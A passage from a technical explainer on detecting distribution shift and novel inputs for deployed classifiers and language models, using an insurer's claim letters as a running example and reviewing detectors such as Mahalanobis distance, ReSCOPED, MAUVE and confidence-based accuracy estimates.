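The deployer can instead cluster the January and June letters together. Ten letters about pets among 1,000 June letters might form a cluster that contains no January letters. With equal samples and no drift, a given cluster of ten would contain only June letters about once in 1,000 times. Among 50 clusters of that size, at least one would contain only June letters about 5% of the time, so finding one would justify reading the ten letters but not much more.

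Maximum mean discrepancy and the classifier two-sample test can detect changes in the shape of the embedding distribution that leave its average and covariance the same. Commercial tools may use other methods. IBM's watsonx.governance, for example, trains an autoencoder (a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it) on baseline embeddings and sets its threshold from the resulting distances. The deployer has to supply the baseline embeddings.

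### Scoring single inputs

A batch test can show that June's letters differ from January's, but the insurer needs a score for each letter if it wants to send unfamiliar ones to a clerk as they arrive.

One simple score is a letter's distance to the nearest baseline letters. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2025), a paper on chatbots that answer from a fixed collection of documents, includes a version that flags a question if its distance to the k-th nearest familiar question exceeds a threshold. Choosing k larger than 1 helps because a single stray pet letter in January would otherwise make all later ones look familiar. With k = 5, a pet letter would stand out unless the baseline contained at least five similar ones.

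#### Mahalanobis distance

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an embedding is from the baseline average, taking into account how much the baseline varies in each direction. Its square is

D²(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

where z is the new embedding, μ is the baseline average and Σ is the baseline covariance matrix. Suppose that an embedding has two unrelated numbers, with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5, and that the average is (0, 0). The embeddings (2, 0) and (0, 2) are equally far from the average in ordinary distance. But D² is (2/2)² = 1 for the first and (2/0.5)² = 16 for the second, because baseline letters rarely vary that much in the second number.

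The formula treats the baseline as a single cluster, so it can fail badly when there are several. If the baseline letters are split evenly between −1 and +1, then μ = 0 and Σ = 1. A strange letter at 0 gets a D² of 0, lower than any baseline letter's, even though the nearest baseline letter is 1 away. A common solution is to compute a separate average for each category and use the smallest resulting distance. If the letters in each category have a standard deviation of 0.1, the letter at 0 gets a D² of (1/0.1)² = 100. The insurer could use the model's own answers as the categories, without having clerks check them.

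#### How many baseline letters it takes

A covariance matrix for 3,072 numbers has about 4.7 million separate entries. If the baseline has fewer letters than the embedding has numbers, Σ has no inverse and D² is undefined. *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance* (Talur, Smirnov and Missault, 2026) found that the distance works poorly with few examples and proposed a shrinkage estimate, which pulls the noisy covariance towards a simpler one. Shorter embeddings also help, and can perform almost as well. On a standard benchmark, Google's older model scored 68.2 with 1,536 numbers and 68.0 with 768.

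Even when the inverse exists, a threshold set on the same letters used to compute Σ can be far too low. With 1,000 letters and 768 numbers per embedding, the average D² of those letters is exactly 768. For new letters from the same distribution, it is about 3,300, assuming a normal distribution, so the threshold would flag nearly all of them. With 30,000 letters, the averages are 768 and about 790, and the problem almost disappears. A safer procedure is to leave some January letters out of the calculation of Σ and set the threshold at, for example, the score that only 1% of them exceed. This would send about ten ordinary letters a day to the clerks.

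#### Averaging within a letter

Averaging the token embeddings in a letter creates the same blind spots as averaging the embeddings of a month's letters. *AP-OOD* (2026) gives a toy example in which familiar and novel texts have different token embeddings but the same average, so the Mahalanobis distance cannot separate them. In practice, a more common problem may be one odd sentence in a long letter, which hardly moves the average. The insurer could embed each paragraph separately and keep the highest score, but this would take more computation and cause more false alarms.

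Some detectors compare activations at several layers instead of relying on a single embedding. *Prototype Fusion* (Gul, Elmahallawy and colleagues, 2026) does this for images, but the method needs access to the monitored network's internal layers and a small labelled sample from its training distribution, and a deployer of a hosted model has neither.

### The 2026 study of frozen encoders

*Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) tests whether modern encoders can be used to detect subtly novel inputs without class labels or fine-tuning for the task. Researchers used to think that one or the other was necessary. The study compares two detectors using frozen encoders, which receive no further training, across 59 pairings of encoder and task, 51 in vision and 8 in language.

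One detector is the Mahalanobis distance with a single average and covariance. The other, ReSCOPED, trains a small diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from embeddings. This gives an estimate of how the density of familiar embeddings changes around any point. The score is

T(z) = ‖s(z)‖² / κ(z)

where s(z) is the slope of the logarithm of the density and κ(z) measures its curvature. If the embeddings follow a standard normal distribution with d numbers, s(z) = −z and κ = d, so T = ‖z‖²/d. A typical embedding has a squared length of about d, which makes T about 1. An embedding twice as far from the centre has T = 4, and one exactly at the centre has T = 0. The density is highest at the centre, but when d is large almost no embeddings lie there. ReSCOPED therefore treats both values as unusual, while the Mahalanobis distance gives the centre its most familiar score.

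With CIFAR-100 photographs as the familiar images and CIFAR-10 photographs as the novel ones, ReSCOPED nearly matched fine-tuned models, reaching an AUROC of 0.943 on DINOv3-L, a large image encoder from Meta. With the datasets reversed, both detectors reached about 0.97. C2IR, which synthesises stand-ins for the training images, scored 0.911 on that reversed task, but it had no real familiar images to work with.

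The choice of detector mattered less as the encoders got larger:

| Familiar data | Encoder | Mahalanobis | ReSCOPED | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-200 photographs | DINOv3 small | 0.707 | 0.614 | 0.093 |
| | DINOv3 base | 0.797 | 0.834 | 0.037 |
| | DINOv3 large | 0.887 | 0.882 | 0.005 |
| Film reviews (SST) | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.939 | 0.764 | 0.175 |
| | Qwen3-1.7B | 0.934 | 0.876 | 0.058 |
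| | Qwen3-4B | 0.951 | 0.949 | 0.002 |

A third dataset, CLINC150, is closer to the insurer's problem. It contains short requests to an assistant, and the novel inputs are requests the assistant does not cover. The Mahalanobis distance scored 0.856 with the smallest Qwen3 encoder and 0.903 with the largest. These results suggest that a deployer should focus on choosing an encoder and can use the simpler detector. Newer and larger encoders aren't always better, since the much older BERT scored 0.965 on the film reviews, higher than any Qwen3 model. The insurer could test encoders on its own letters by fitting a detector to motor and home letters and measuring how well it picks out travel letters.

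ReSCOPED can score a prompt before the model starts its answer. With embeddings from Qwen3-4B, it added 5.4 milliseconds on one graphics card, but this figure assumes that the model has already computed the embeddings. For a hosted model, the insurer would have to run a second encoder on every letter, which takes longer.

#### A baseline as the familiar sample

Both detectors work without labels but must be fitted to a sample of familiar data. For CIFAR-100, Barkley and colleagues used the dataset's training images. A deployer would have to use its baseline instead, so a high score would mean only that a letter is unlike January's letters.

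The experiments support this reading. DINOv3's training set was much larger and may well have included many images like the "novel" ones. The detectors could still separate the two sets because they measured distance from the sample, not from the encoder's training data. The insurer's dialect letters would therefore get low scores, because the baseline contains them too.

### Monitoring without access to the model or its data

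A study at the Politecnico di Torino, with co-authors and funding from the Reale Mutua insurance group, assumed much the same lack of access as the deployer of a hosted model has. Piano, Garcea and colleagues (2024), in *Drift Detection for Black Box Deep Learning Models*, embedded images with encoders unrelated to the monitored model and compared windows of data by their Hellinger distance. For two sets of shares p and q, this is

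H = √(1 − Σ √(pⱼ qⱼ))

The Hellinger distance H is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. If an insurer's mix of motor, home and travel letters changes from 50/30/20 to 40/30/30, the sum of √(pᵢqᵢ) over the three categories is 0.992, and H = √(1 − 0.992) is about 0.09.

Piano and colleagues made windows of 1,000 images and replaced between 0% and 100% of the images in each window with images from a new distribution. They computed an AUROC for whole windows. This is the probability that a window with drift was further from the reference than a window without it. The table shows three of the four shifts they tested.

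| Shift | Source of embeddings | 10% new | 20% new | 30% new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits gain colour | The monitored model | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| | Encoder trained on CIFAR-10 | 0.590 | 0.839 | 0.954 |
| Invoices gain a background colour | The monitored model | 0.975 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| | Encoder trained on ImageNet | 0.822 | 0.997 | 1.000 |
| Invoices gain a background picture | The monitored model | 0.503 | 0.536 | 0.606 |
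| | Encoder trained on ImageNet | 0.752 | 0.983 | 1.000 |

Piano and colleagues conclude that their method detects all of these shifts accurately once more than 20% of the images are new. At 10%, the result depends heavily on the encoder. On the coloured digits, the CIFAR-10 encoder was barely better than chance, but an encoder trained on LAION-5B, a huge collection of web images, scored 0.988. A broadly trained encoder seems a better choice than a narrowly trained one. For the insurer, 20% of a day's post is 200 letters, and a new kind of claim could cause a lot of trouble before it reached that number.

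The invoices with background pictures show why a high AUROC isn't always desirable. The pictures hardly changed the monitored model's embeddings, and earlier work had found that they hardly affected its performance. The unrelated encoder detected them easily, so an alarm based on it would have been correct about the images but of little use to the business. Piano and colleagues warn of such false alarms and note that the opposite error is also possible. They assume that the deployer collects a small reference sample when it starts using the model, so their method detects drift relative to that point. They tested the method only on images.

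### Prompts sent to language models

In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) studied prompts from WildChat, a collection of a million messages that people sent to OpenAI's models. They measured the shift between two sets of prompts with MAUVE, which groups the prompts' embeddings into clusters and compares how each set is distributed across them. A score of 1 means the sets match, and a score near 0 means they hardly overlap. Each comparison used 1,000 English prompts from each set.

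To see whether distribution shift affected answer quality, researchers fine-tuned small models on one group of prompts and compared them with models fine-tuned on prompts from the group being tested. GPT-4o judged which model gave the better answer.

| Difference between the prompts | MAUVE | Mismatched model lost | Mismatched model won |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random samples) | 0.96 | | |
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
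| Kind of user | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Place | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

Prompts change over time, and both the shift and the losses grew as the gap between training and testing widened. But MAUVE predicted harm poorly across different kinds of shift. MAUVE scores showed slightly more shift over time than between kinds of user, yet the mismatched models lost twice as often between kinds of user. The design may partly explain this, because the two models in the time comparison shared some of their training period, while those in the user comparison trained on different groups. Either way, a deployer can't convert a MAUVE of 0.6 into an expected loss of quality. The results also come from models with 7 to 14 billion parameters fine-tuned on these prompts, so a large hosted model might be affected much less.

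Microsoft avoids embeddings in a monitor for an office assistant that serves hundreds of millions of users. Privacy rules prevent its engineers from reading most of the prompts. Instead, a language model inside the protected system assigns values for properties such as intent, tone and expected output. With a few directly measured properties, such as length, there are 21 in all, and the engineers see only these. Levit, Ledgard and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications*, compare the shares of each value in live traffic and in a test set. For each property, the alignment score is

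a = max(0, 1 − d / d₀)

where d is the distance between the two sets of shares and d₀ is the average distance after randomly shuffling the test set's shares among the values. An overall score then combines the properties, giving less weight to those that largely repeat others.

The company's old hand-made test set for creating Excel files scored only 0.284 against a week of live traffic in April 2026. A synthetic set built to match the traffic scored 0.917. The assistant's accuracy rating, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 4.29 on the old set and 3.71 on the synthetic set, so the old set probably made the product look better than it was. The insurer could make the same comparison between its live letters and the letters it used to choose its vendor.

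Staff can understand "more complaints about delays" far more easily than a change in 3,072 numbers. But a fixed list of properties only captures changes that its values describe. If the list has no value for pets, the language model might label a letter about a sick dog "unknown" or choose the closest existing value. A new version of the language model might also label the same letters differently, so the insurer would have to relabel its baseline after an update, just as it would have to re-embed the baseline after changing encoders.

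## Why inputs with a new meaning are hard to detect

An input is semantically novel if its meaning or category was absent from training. For example, when the insurer starts to sell pet policies, letters about sick dogs fit none of the model's three categories, so the model can't sort them correctly. A blurred scan of a letter about a car crash only looks different. Its correct category is still "motor", and the model may well choose it.

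*Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes far novelty, which differs from the familiar data in both meaning and style, from near novelty, which has a similar meaning or style. A restaurant menu sent to the insurer by mistake is far novelty. The insurer has only just begun to cover caravans, so a letter about a damaged one is new, but it is near novelty because it mentions wheels, a kitchen and a holiday, which also appear in familiar letters.

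Researchers disagree about what to call the task. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses "open-set recognition" for finding new classes within the same domain and "out-of-distribution detection" for finding any data from outside the training distribution. Fang and colleagues treat the two as one task when there is more than one known class. A deployer therefore can't tell from a product's name which kind of novelty it detects.

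### The task decides which differences count

Ahmed and Courville (2019), in *Detecting semantic anomalies*, give the example of a kitchen with a bed in the middle. This is an anomaly for a model that names the type of room, but the odd setting should make no difference to a model that names the main object in a picture. Ahmed and Courville argue that a model should cope with changes irrelevant to its task, such as a different camera, and that a detector should flag only changes in what the task depends on.

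Many benchmarks blur this distinction by treating one dataset, such as photographs of objects, as familiar and a very different one, such as pictures of house numbers, as novel. Simple image statistics can separate such datasets, and Ahmed and Courville found that trivial methods did reasonably well on them. A high AUROC may therefore show only that a detector recognizes the quirks of each dataset. Ahmed and Courville recommend holding out one class at a time from a single dataset, including classes that are hard to tell apart, such as kinds of spider or snake.

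### Softmax and energy scores

A classifier gives each class a raw score, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits f₁, …, f_K into probabilities that add up to 1. The maximum softmax score is the largest of these probabilities:

MSP(x) = maxₖ exp(fₖ) / Σ exp(f_c)

The energy score depends on the overall size of the logits:

E(x) = T log Σ exp(f_c / T)

Both sums run over all the classes, and T is a setting called the temperature, here 1. With either score, a low value suggests that the input is novel. Three invented letters show how the scores differ:

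| Letter | Logits (motor, home, travel) | Maximum softmax | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary car crash | 8, 5, 4 | 0.94 | 8.07 |
| A car that hit the customer's garage | 8, 8, 0 | 0.50 | 8.69 |
| A sick dog | 4, 1, 0 | 0.94 | 4.07 |

The maximum softmax score flags only the garage letter, which is familiar but ambiguous. This score can't distinguish the car crash from the sick dog because it depends only on the differences between the logits. The energy score does distinguish them here, though a real dog letter could also get high logits.

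If its vendor returns log probabilities, the insurer could use them to compute the softmax score but not the energy score. The log probability of a class is its logit minus log Σ exp(f_c), so adding 4 to every logit leaves the log probabilities unchanged but changes the energy score by 4.

### The argument that detectors measure the wrong thing

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that no score of this kind can detect novelty reliably. Their main argument is about classifiers trained only on the known classes:

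1. To detect novelty is to work out whether an input came from a different distribution.
2. Training rewards a classifier for telling the known classes apart, so it may never learn what distinguishes them from anything else.
3. Confidence scores, such as the maximum softmax, measure doubt about which known class is right. Familiar inputs can be ambiguous, and the model can be confident about novel ones.
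4. Distance scores, such as the Mahalanobis distance, measure how unusual an input's features are. A novel input can have ordinary features if the model never learned the ones that would give it away.
5. Both kinds of score will therefore make errors that no change to the formula can remove.

#### Features that the classifier never learned

Li and colleagues trained a small network to classify photographs of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy. They then showed it dogs, which it had not been trained to distinguish from cats. The dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with those of the cats, and the Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537, barely better than chance.

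Three classes are an extreme case, so Li and colleagues also studied four networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They trained a linear classifier on the networks' features for both familiar and novel images, then tested it on other images from the same sets. Real detectors can't train on the novel images they will face, yet even with this advantage the classifier could not clearly separate the two kinds on the harder datasets. Li and colleagues call the remaining error irreducible, which is a little too strong because a non-linear classifier might find a difference that a linear one misses.

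Irrelevant features caused further errors. Li and colleagues used the novel images to find the 32 to 256 most useful feature dimensions and computed the Mahalanobis distance from those alone. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the dimensions that worked best for one novel dataset made detection worse on two others, one of textures and one of wildlife. A deployer would have to choose the dimensions before the novel inputs arrived, and the features that reveal letters about pets may be useless for detecting letters about computer fraud.

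#### Confidence about the wrong question

Some ImageNet photographs show several objects, so more than one label could be right. Classifiers are less certain about these images, even though they are familiar. When Li and colleagues used confidence scores to separate them from novel images, the AUROC was only about 0.6. A confidence cut-off that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted more than 60% of novel ones, on average across 14 models.

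The evidence from text is harder to interpret. Li and colleagues tested a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. At the same cut-off, its confidence scores accepted more than 95% of the examples from one new dataset, SNLI, and more than 92% from another, QNLI. A random score would accept 95%. SNLI has the same task and the same three answers, so its examples come from a new source but don't have a new kind of meaning, and accepting them may be correct. QNLI is a better test of detecting new meaning because it pairs questions with sentences that may answer them.

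#### Attempted remedies

One remedy is to train the classifier with an extra class for everything else. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It put bottles and cans in "other", since they resemble cups, but failed to do the same for hamsters and mice. Another remedy is to train the model to be unsure about a wide range of outliers. This improved detection of most new classes, but reduced accuracy by more than 10% on familiar classes whose appearance had changed. The insurer would be worse off with this method if blurred scans are more common than new kinds of claim.

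The insurer can add "none of these" to the answers it offers the language model. The argument about narrow training is weaker here, because the model's training data probably covered pets and caravans as well as cars. The model still has to infer the boundaries of the insurer's categories, and it might put the caravan under travel.

A detector can score an input by estimating how probable it is under the familiar distribution, and a language model's perplexity is based on this kind of estimate. Li and colleagues use two bell curves to show why this approach can fail even when the estimate is perfect. Suppose familiar inputs are centred on 0 and novel ones on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar inputs gives −2 and 2 the same density, although an input of −2 is far more likely to be familiar. Using this density as the score gives an AUROC of about 0.86. Using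 the input itself, with larger numbers counting as more novel, gives 0.92, but choosing that score requires already knowing where the novel inputs will be.

### Results from larger encoders

Encoders trained on broad data give much better results. Barkley and colleagues, for example, used the DINOv3-L encoder with the Mahalanobis distance and reached an average AUROC of 0.991 on the easier image tests, and 0.865 and 0.908 on two tests of near novelty.

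These results don't contradict the argument about narrow classifiers. A network trained only to separate cats from trucks doesn't need to represent what makes a dog different, while an encoder trained on a huge variety of images keeps many distinctions that may be useful later. Li and colleagues included one such encoder, the largest DINOv2 model, which is a generation older. On a hard set of near-novel images, even the linear classifier that had access to novel examples fell more than 0.05 short of a perfect AUROC, and the real detectors did worse. Larger encoders therefore reduce the problem but don't remove it, and a detector with a high average score can still miss the particular novelty a deployer meets.

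Detectors have a known weakness on specialised subjects. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, studied datasets that each cover a single domain, such as medical or satellite images. They used a general encoder, without further training, to measure each image's distance to the nearest familiar images. With a cut-off that accepted 95% of familiar images, this detector wrongly accepted 0.9% of images from other domains, but 79.7% of images from new classes in the same domain. Specialised classifiers can also fail on images from other domains. One set trained on medical images accepted 53% of handwritten digits as familiar.

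Yang, Kar and colleagues therefore combine the two, using a general encoder to reject images from other domains and a specialised classifier's features to look for new classes among the rest. The insurer could build the first stage from its baseline letters, but the second would need a classifier trained on the insurer's own categories. *ICONIC-444* (2026), a dataset of industrial images, provides further evidence that general models struggle with specialised material. CLIP, a general model that relates images to text, correctly identified only 20% of familiar images on a task with images of almonds. Three detectors based on CLIP generally did worse than specialised detectors.

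Yang, Yu and Desell (2025), in *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, prove a more general limit. Suppose an input has two independent parts and the encoder's training task depends only on the first. If the encoder keeps only what its task requires, the embedding contains no information about the second part, so no detector that relies on the embedding can detect when that part is new. In one example, a network trained without labels on photographs of faces failed to detect new facial expressions because its features gave little weight to the mouth and eyebrows.

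Real encoders usually keep more than the minimum information, so this guarantee of failure rarely applies exactly. Yang, Yu and Desell show that detection is also unreliable when the embedding contains very little of the relevant information. An encoder that represents the topic of the insurer's letters well might retain little information about whether a customer owns or rents the home. That would matter if the insurer began to cover tenants under a separate policy.

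### When detection is learnable

Fang and colleagues studied the conditions under which a detector that has seen only familiar data can learn to find whatever novelty comes later. If a share α of the inputs is novel, a detection rule's overall error is

R_α = (1 − α) R_in + α R_out

where R_in is its error on familiar inputs and R_out its error on novel ones. Detection is learnable only if, for every α,

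lowest R_α = (1 − α) × lowest R_in + α × lowest R_out

The left side is the lowest error that a single rule can achieve on the mixture. The right side is the lowest error achievable with one rule for the familiar inputs and another for the novel ones. The two sides are equal only if a single rule can do as well as the two rules together.

The condition can fail when familiar and novel inputs overlap. Suppose familiar inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and novel ones from 0.5 to 1.5. Calling everything familiar makes no errors on familiar inputs, and calling everything novel makes none on novel inputs, so the right side is 0. But an input of 0.7 could be either kind, and if half of all inputs are novel, even the best rule misclassifies 25% of all inputs. The best rule calls everything in the overlap familiar if only 1% of inputs are novel, and novel if 99% are. Familiar data alone can't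 show which choice is better. Even a detector that used both distributions could not exceed an AUROC of 0.875.

Fang and colleagues conjectured that when familiar and novel inputs don't overlap, detection is learnable if some available rule makes no errors and the set of available rules is simple enough for ordinary learning. Garov and Chaudhuri disproved this using rules that each accept every number from 0 to 1 except one. If every novel input equals the excluded number, a detector cannot identify that number from any finite sample of familiar inputs.

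Fang and colleagues also prove that detection can be learned under some conditions. If a minimum distance separates novel inputs from familiar ones and all inputs lie in a bounded region, a nearest-neighbour detector becomes accurate as its sample grows. This covers far novelty, such as the restaurant menu. A large enough network can also learn to detect non-overlapping novelty if the number of possible inputs is finite. There are finitely many possible letters under 1,000 words, but far too many for this result to help the insurer. Detection is also learnable when there are only a few possible familiar distributions and, for each of them, one rule comes close to the lowest possible error on both the familiar inputs and every kind of novelty that might occur.

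Near novelty remains an open question in this theory because the new inputs may overlap with familiar ones. Fang later extended the impossibility results to AUROC, so they don't depend on choosing a poor cut-off. A deployer can't check conditions about novel inputs before those inputs arrive, so it can only choose a detector for the kinds of novelty it expects.

### Novel inputs that resemble the pretraining data

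A letter about a sick dog is new to the insurer's task, but the vendor's training data probably contained plenty of text about sick dogs. In *Can Pre-Trained Networks Detect Familiar Out-of-Distribution Data?*, Miyai, Yu and colleagues (2023) studied this situation with images. They took networks pretrained on ImageNet and trained only a new final layer to recognise the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. They used the maximum softmax score to detect two kinds of novel image: low-resolution scenes unlike the pretraining data, and ImageNet photographs from classes outside CIFAR-100. The networks had not trained on these photographs, but had pretrained on very similar ones.

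| Network | Pretraining | Accuracy on familiar images | AUROC, unlike pretraining data | AUROC, like pretraining data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | With labels | 74% | 0.738 | 0.800 |
| ResNet-50 | Without labels (MoCo v2) | 72% | 0.680 | 0.492 |
| ViT-S | With labels | 76% | 0.752 | 0.895 |
| ViT-S | Without labels (DINO) | 76% | 0.782 | 0.566 |

The networks pretrained without labels were about as accurate on familiar images as those pretrained with labels, but close to chance at detecting novel images that resembled their pretraining data. Miyai and colleagues attribute this to how pretraining arranges the features. Pretraining with labels pulls images of the same class together, so a novel class tends to form a compact group away from the known classes. Pretraining without labels leaves the images more scattered, and some fall in regions that the final layer assigns to a known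 class with high confidence. CLIP had the same weakness, with an AUROC of 0.680, compared with 0.934 for a network of the same design pretrained with labels.

The features still contained the information needed to detect the novel images. When Miyai and colleagues ignored the final layer and measured each image's distance to its nearest neighbours in the familiar data, MoCo v2's AUROC rose from 0.492 to 1.000. The perfect score is a little suspicious because CIFAR-100's images are small and blurry while ImageNet's are sharp, so the detector may have responded partly to appearance. The improvement was smaller, from 0.854 to 0.964, when the familiar data was Caltech-101, a set of ordinary photographs.

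A deployer usually can't tell whether its own model has this problem. That depends on whether the pretraining data contained similar inputs and how pretraining arranged them, and a vendor may disclose neither. If the model confidently answers "home" for a dog letter, the deployer can't infer whether the model was trained on thousands of similar letters or none. The experiments cover image classifiers with a retrained final layer, so they don't show how often a hosted language model would fail in this way. But they give the insurer a reason to compare letters with its own baseline in a separate encoder rather than rely on the model's confidence alone.

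### New policies in old words and facts that have changed

Suppose the insurer launches a home emergency policy, which pays for a plumber within hours, and creates a fourth category for it. Customers with the new policy write "a pipe has burst and the kitchen is flooding", just as customers with ordinary home insurance always have. The right category depends on which policy the customer bought, and the letter may not mention that. If it doesn't, the old and new letters overlap completely, and neither a better encoder nor more baseline letters can separate them. The insurer has to give the model the missing information, for instance by looking up the policy number and adding the result to the instructions.

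The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) uses "semantic shift" for any change in the relationship between inputs and answers, including concept shift. A tool advertised as detecting semantic shift may therefore be designed to detect new categories, changed answers or both.

The correct answer to an input can change when a fact changes after training. Suppose the insurer also uses the model to check whether travel claims are valid, and a new law raises the minimum delay for a claim from three hours to four. A customer then writes about a delay of three and a half hours. The model has seen many such letters and confidently approves the claim, which would have been correct a month earlier. The letter lies close to the baseline in any embedding, so a distance score won't flag it either. Knowing the model's cutoff helps only if the insurer's staff have noticed the new law and can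 pick out the letters it affects.

### Why most alarms about rare inputs are false

Even a very good detector raises mostly false alarms if novel inputs are rare. Suppose that 10 of the insurer's 1,000 daily letters are about pets, and that a detector catches 95% of them while flagging 5% of the 990 ordinary letters. On an average day, it flags 9.5 pet letters and 49.5 ordinary ones. Only 9.5 of the 59 alarms, or about 16%, are right. In general, the share of alarms that are right, called precision, is

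precision = dπ / (dπ + f(1 − π))

where d is the detection rate, f is the false alarm rate and π is the share of inputs that are novel. To make half of the alarms right without missing more pet letters, the insurer would have to reduce the false alarm rate from 5% to just under 1%.

These detection rates are optimistic. If the scores of both kinds of letter follow bell curves of equal width, a detector that catches 95% of the pet letters at a 5% false alarm rate has an AUROC of about 0.99. Barkley and colleagues reported a best AUROC of 0.903 for new kinds of request to an assistant. Under the same assumption, a detector with that AUROC would catch only about 58% of the pet letters at a 5% false alarm rate, and about 10% of its alarms would be correct.

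Ahmed and Courville prefer average precision when novel inputs are rare. It summarises precision over all possible cut-offs and, unlike AUROC, depends on how rare those inputs are. A deployer using it to compare detectors should test with a realistic share of novel inputs, because a test set that is half novel will make precision look far too high.

A detector with 16% precision may still be useful. The 59 or so letters it flags each day include nine or ten pet letters, whereas 59 letters chosen at random would include a pet letter on fewer than half of the days. After a week, the detector will have flagged about 67 pet letters and 347 ordinary ones. The pet letters should resemble one another, while the false alarms are probably more varied, so clerks could group the flagged letters by similarity to find the new topic without reading all 414.

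## Telling harmful shift from harmless shift with few or no labels

A detector can show that the insurer's letters have changed without showing whether the model now sorts them worse. Clerks could find out by checking some of the answers, but that takes time, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate accuracy from the inputs and the model's outputs alone. All of these estimates depend on an assumption about the shift that unlabelled data can't confirm.

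### Why unlabelled data cannot determine accuracy

Suppose two kinds of letter arrive one day, and the team running the model doesn't know whether the insurer has changed its rule on stolen bicycles.

| Letters | Model's answer | Right answer under the old rule | Right answer under the new rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 about burst pipes | Home | Home | Home |
| 400 about bicycles stolen on holiday | Travel | Travel | Home |

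The model's accuracy is 100% under the old rule and 60% under the new one. The team sees only the first two columns, which are the same in both cases, so it cannot determine from them which accuracy is the true one.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that, even with perfect knowledge of the old distribution of inputs and labels and the new distribution of inputs, one can determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new data only if one's assumptions leave a single possible P(y | x) for that data. Assuming covariate shift meets this condition by carrying over the old P(y | x), as long as the new inputs stay within the range of the old ones. Assuming label shift meets it by carrying over the old P(x | y).

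The two assumptions can give very different estimates from the same data. In the invented pneumonia case, 1% of patients have the disease, and 80% of those patients cough, as do 10% of the others, so 10.7% of all patients cough. A model that predicts "no pneumonia" for everyone is 99% accurate. Then the share of patients who cough rises to 17%. If this is covariate shift, a patient with a cough still has a 7% chance of pneumonia, about 1.5% of all patients have it, and the model is 98.5% accurate. If it is label shift, 10% of patients have pneumonia and the model is 90% accurate. Garg and colleagues conclude that no single method can be right in both situations.

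### Estimates from the model's confidence

Many classifiers give a probability with each answer. The probabilities are calibrated if they match how often the model is right, so that 90% of the answers given with a probability of 0.9 are correct. If they are calibrated, their average is an estimate of accuracy. For a model that sorts 800 letters with a probability of 0.98 and 200 with 0.70, the estimate is 92.4%. If the uncertain letters later double to 400 in 1,000, the estimate falls to 86.8%.

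Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring*, prove that this average is an unbiased estimate of accuracy when the model is calibrated. But a model that is calibrated on January's letters may not be calibrated on June's. Confidence is also a poor guide to whether an input is new, since a model can be confident in its answer to an unfamiliar kind of letter, such as one about a sick dog.

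#### NannyML's estimator

The monitoring company NannyML extends the idea to other measures of performance. Suppose a model assigns four travel claims probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1 of being valid, then accepts the first two and rejects the others. The expected number of correct acceptances is 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7, and the expected number of correct rejections is 0.7 + 0.9 = 1.6. Estimated accuracy is therefore 3.3/4, or about 83%. Estimated precision, the share of accepted claims that are valid, is 1.7/2, or 85%.

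According to NannyML's *Confidence-based Performance Estimation (CBPE)*, the method needs a labelled reference sample, separate from the training data, to correct the model's probabilities if they are badly calibrated. It also needs P(y | x) to stay the same and the live inputs not to come from regions the model has never seen. The guide's example is a model trained on young people and used on middle-aged people. Some types of model would give the middle-aged people the probability learned for the oldest of the young people.

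The estimate also has a minimum. A model that picks the more probable of two answers always has a confidence of at least 0.5, so averaging its confidence gives an estimated accuracy of at least 50%, even if its actual accuracy is lower. With the insurer's three categories, the minimum is one third.

#### Average thresholded confidence

Garg and colleagues count confident answers instead of averaging the probabilities. The insurer could apply their method, average thresholded confidence, to its 500 checked letters from January:

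1. The model was wrong on 4% of the letters, so find the confidence level that 4% of them fall below. Say it is 0.62.
2. In June, count the letters with a confidence below 0.62.
3. If 9% fall below it, estimate June's accuracy at 91%.

The percentage of letters below 0.62 has to match the percentage the model got wrong, both before and after the shift, but they don't have to be the same letters. The method works with any score that tends to be higher for correct answers. The version in the table below uses entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible answers.

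The table gives the average gap between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points, after a correction to the models' calibration.

| Shift | Average confidence | Average thresholded confidence |
|---|---|---|
| New photographs of the same objects (ImageNet) | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| Amazon product reviews | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Living things, same subtypes as in training | 10.5 | 4.2 |
| Living things, new subtypes | 26.1 | 11.4 |
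| Objects, new subtypes | 29.9 | 18.3 |

In the last two rows, the classes are the same as in training but their members are new, as if "motor" had come to include caravans. Deployers often face this kind of change, and an estimate that is wrong by 11 or 18 points is little help in deciding whether accuracy has fallen by five points.

#### Correcting the calibration for the shift

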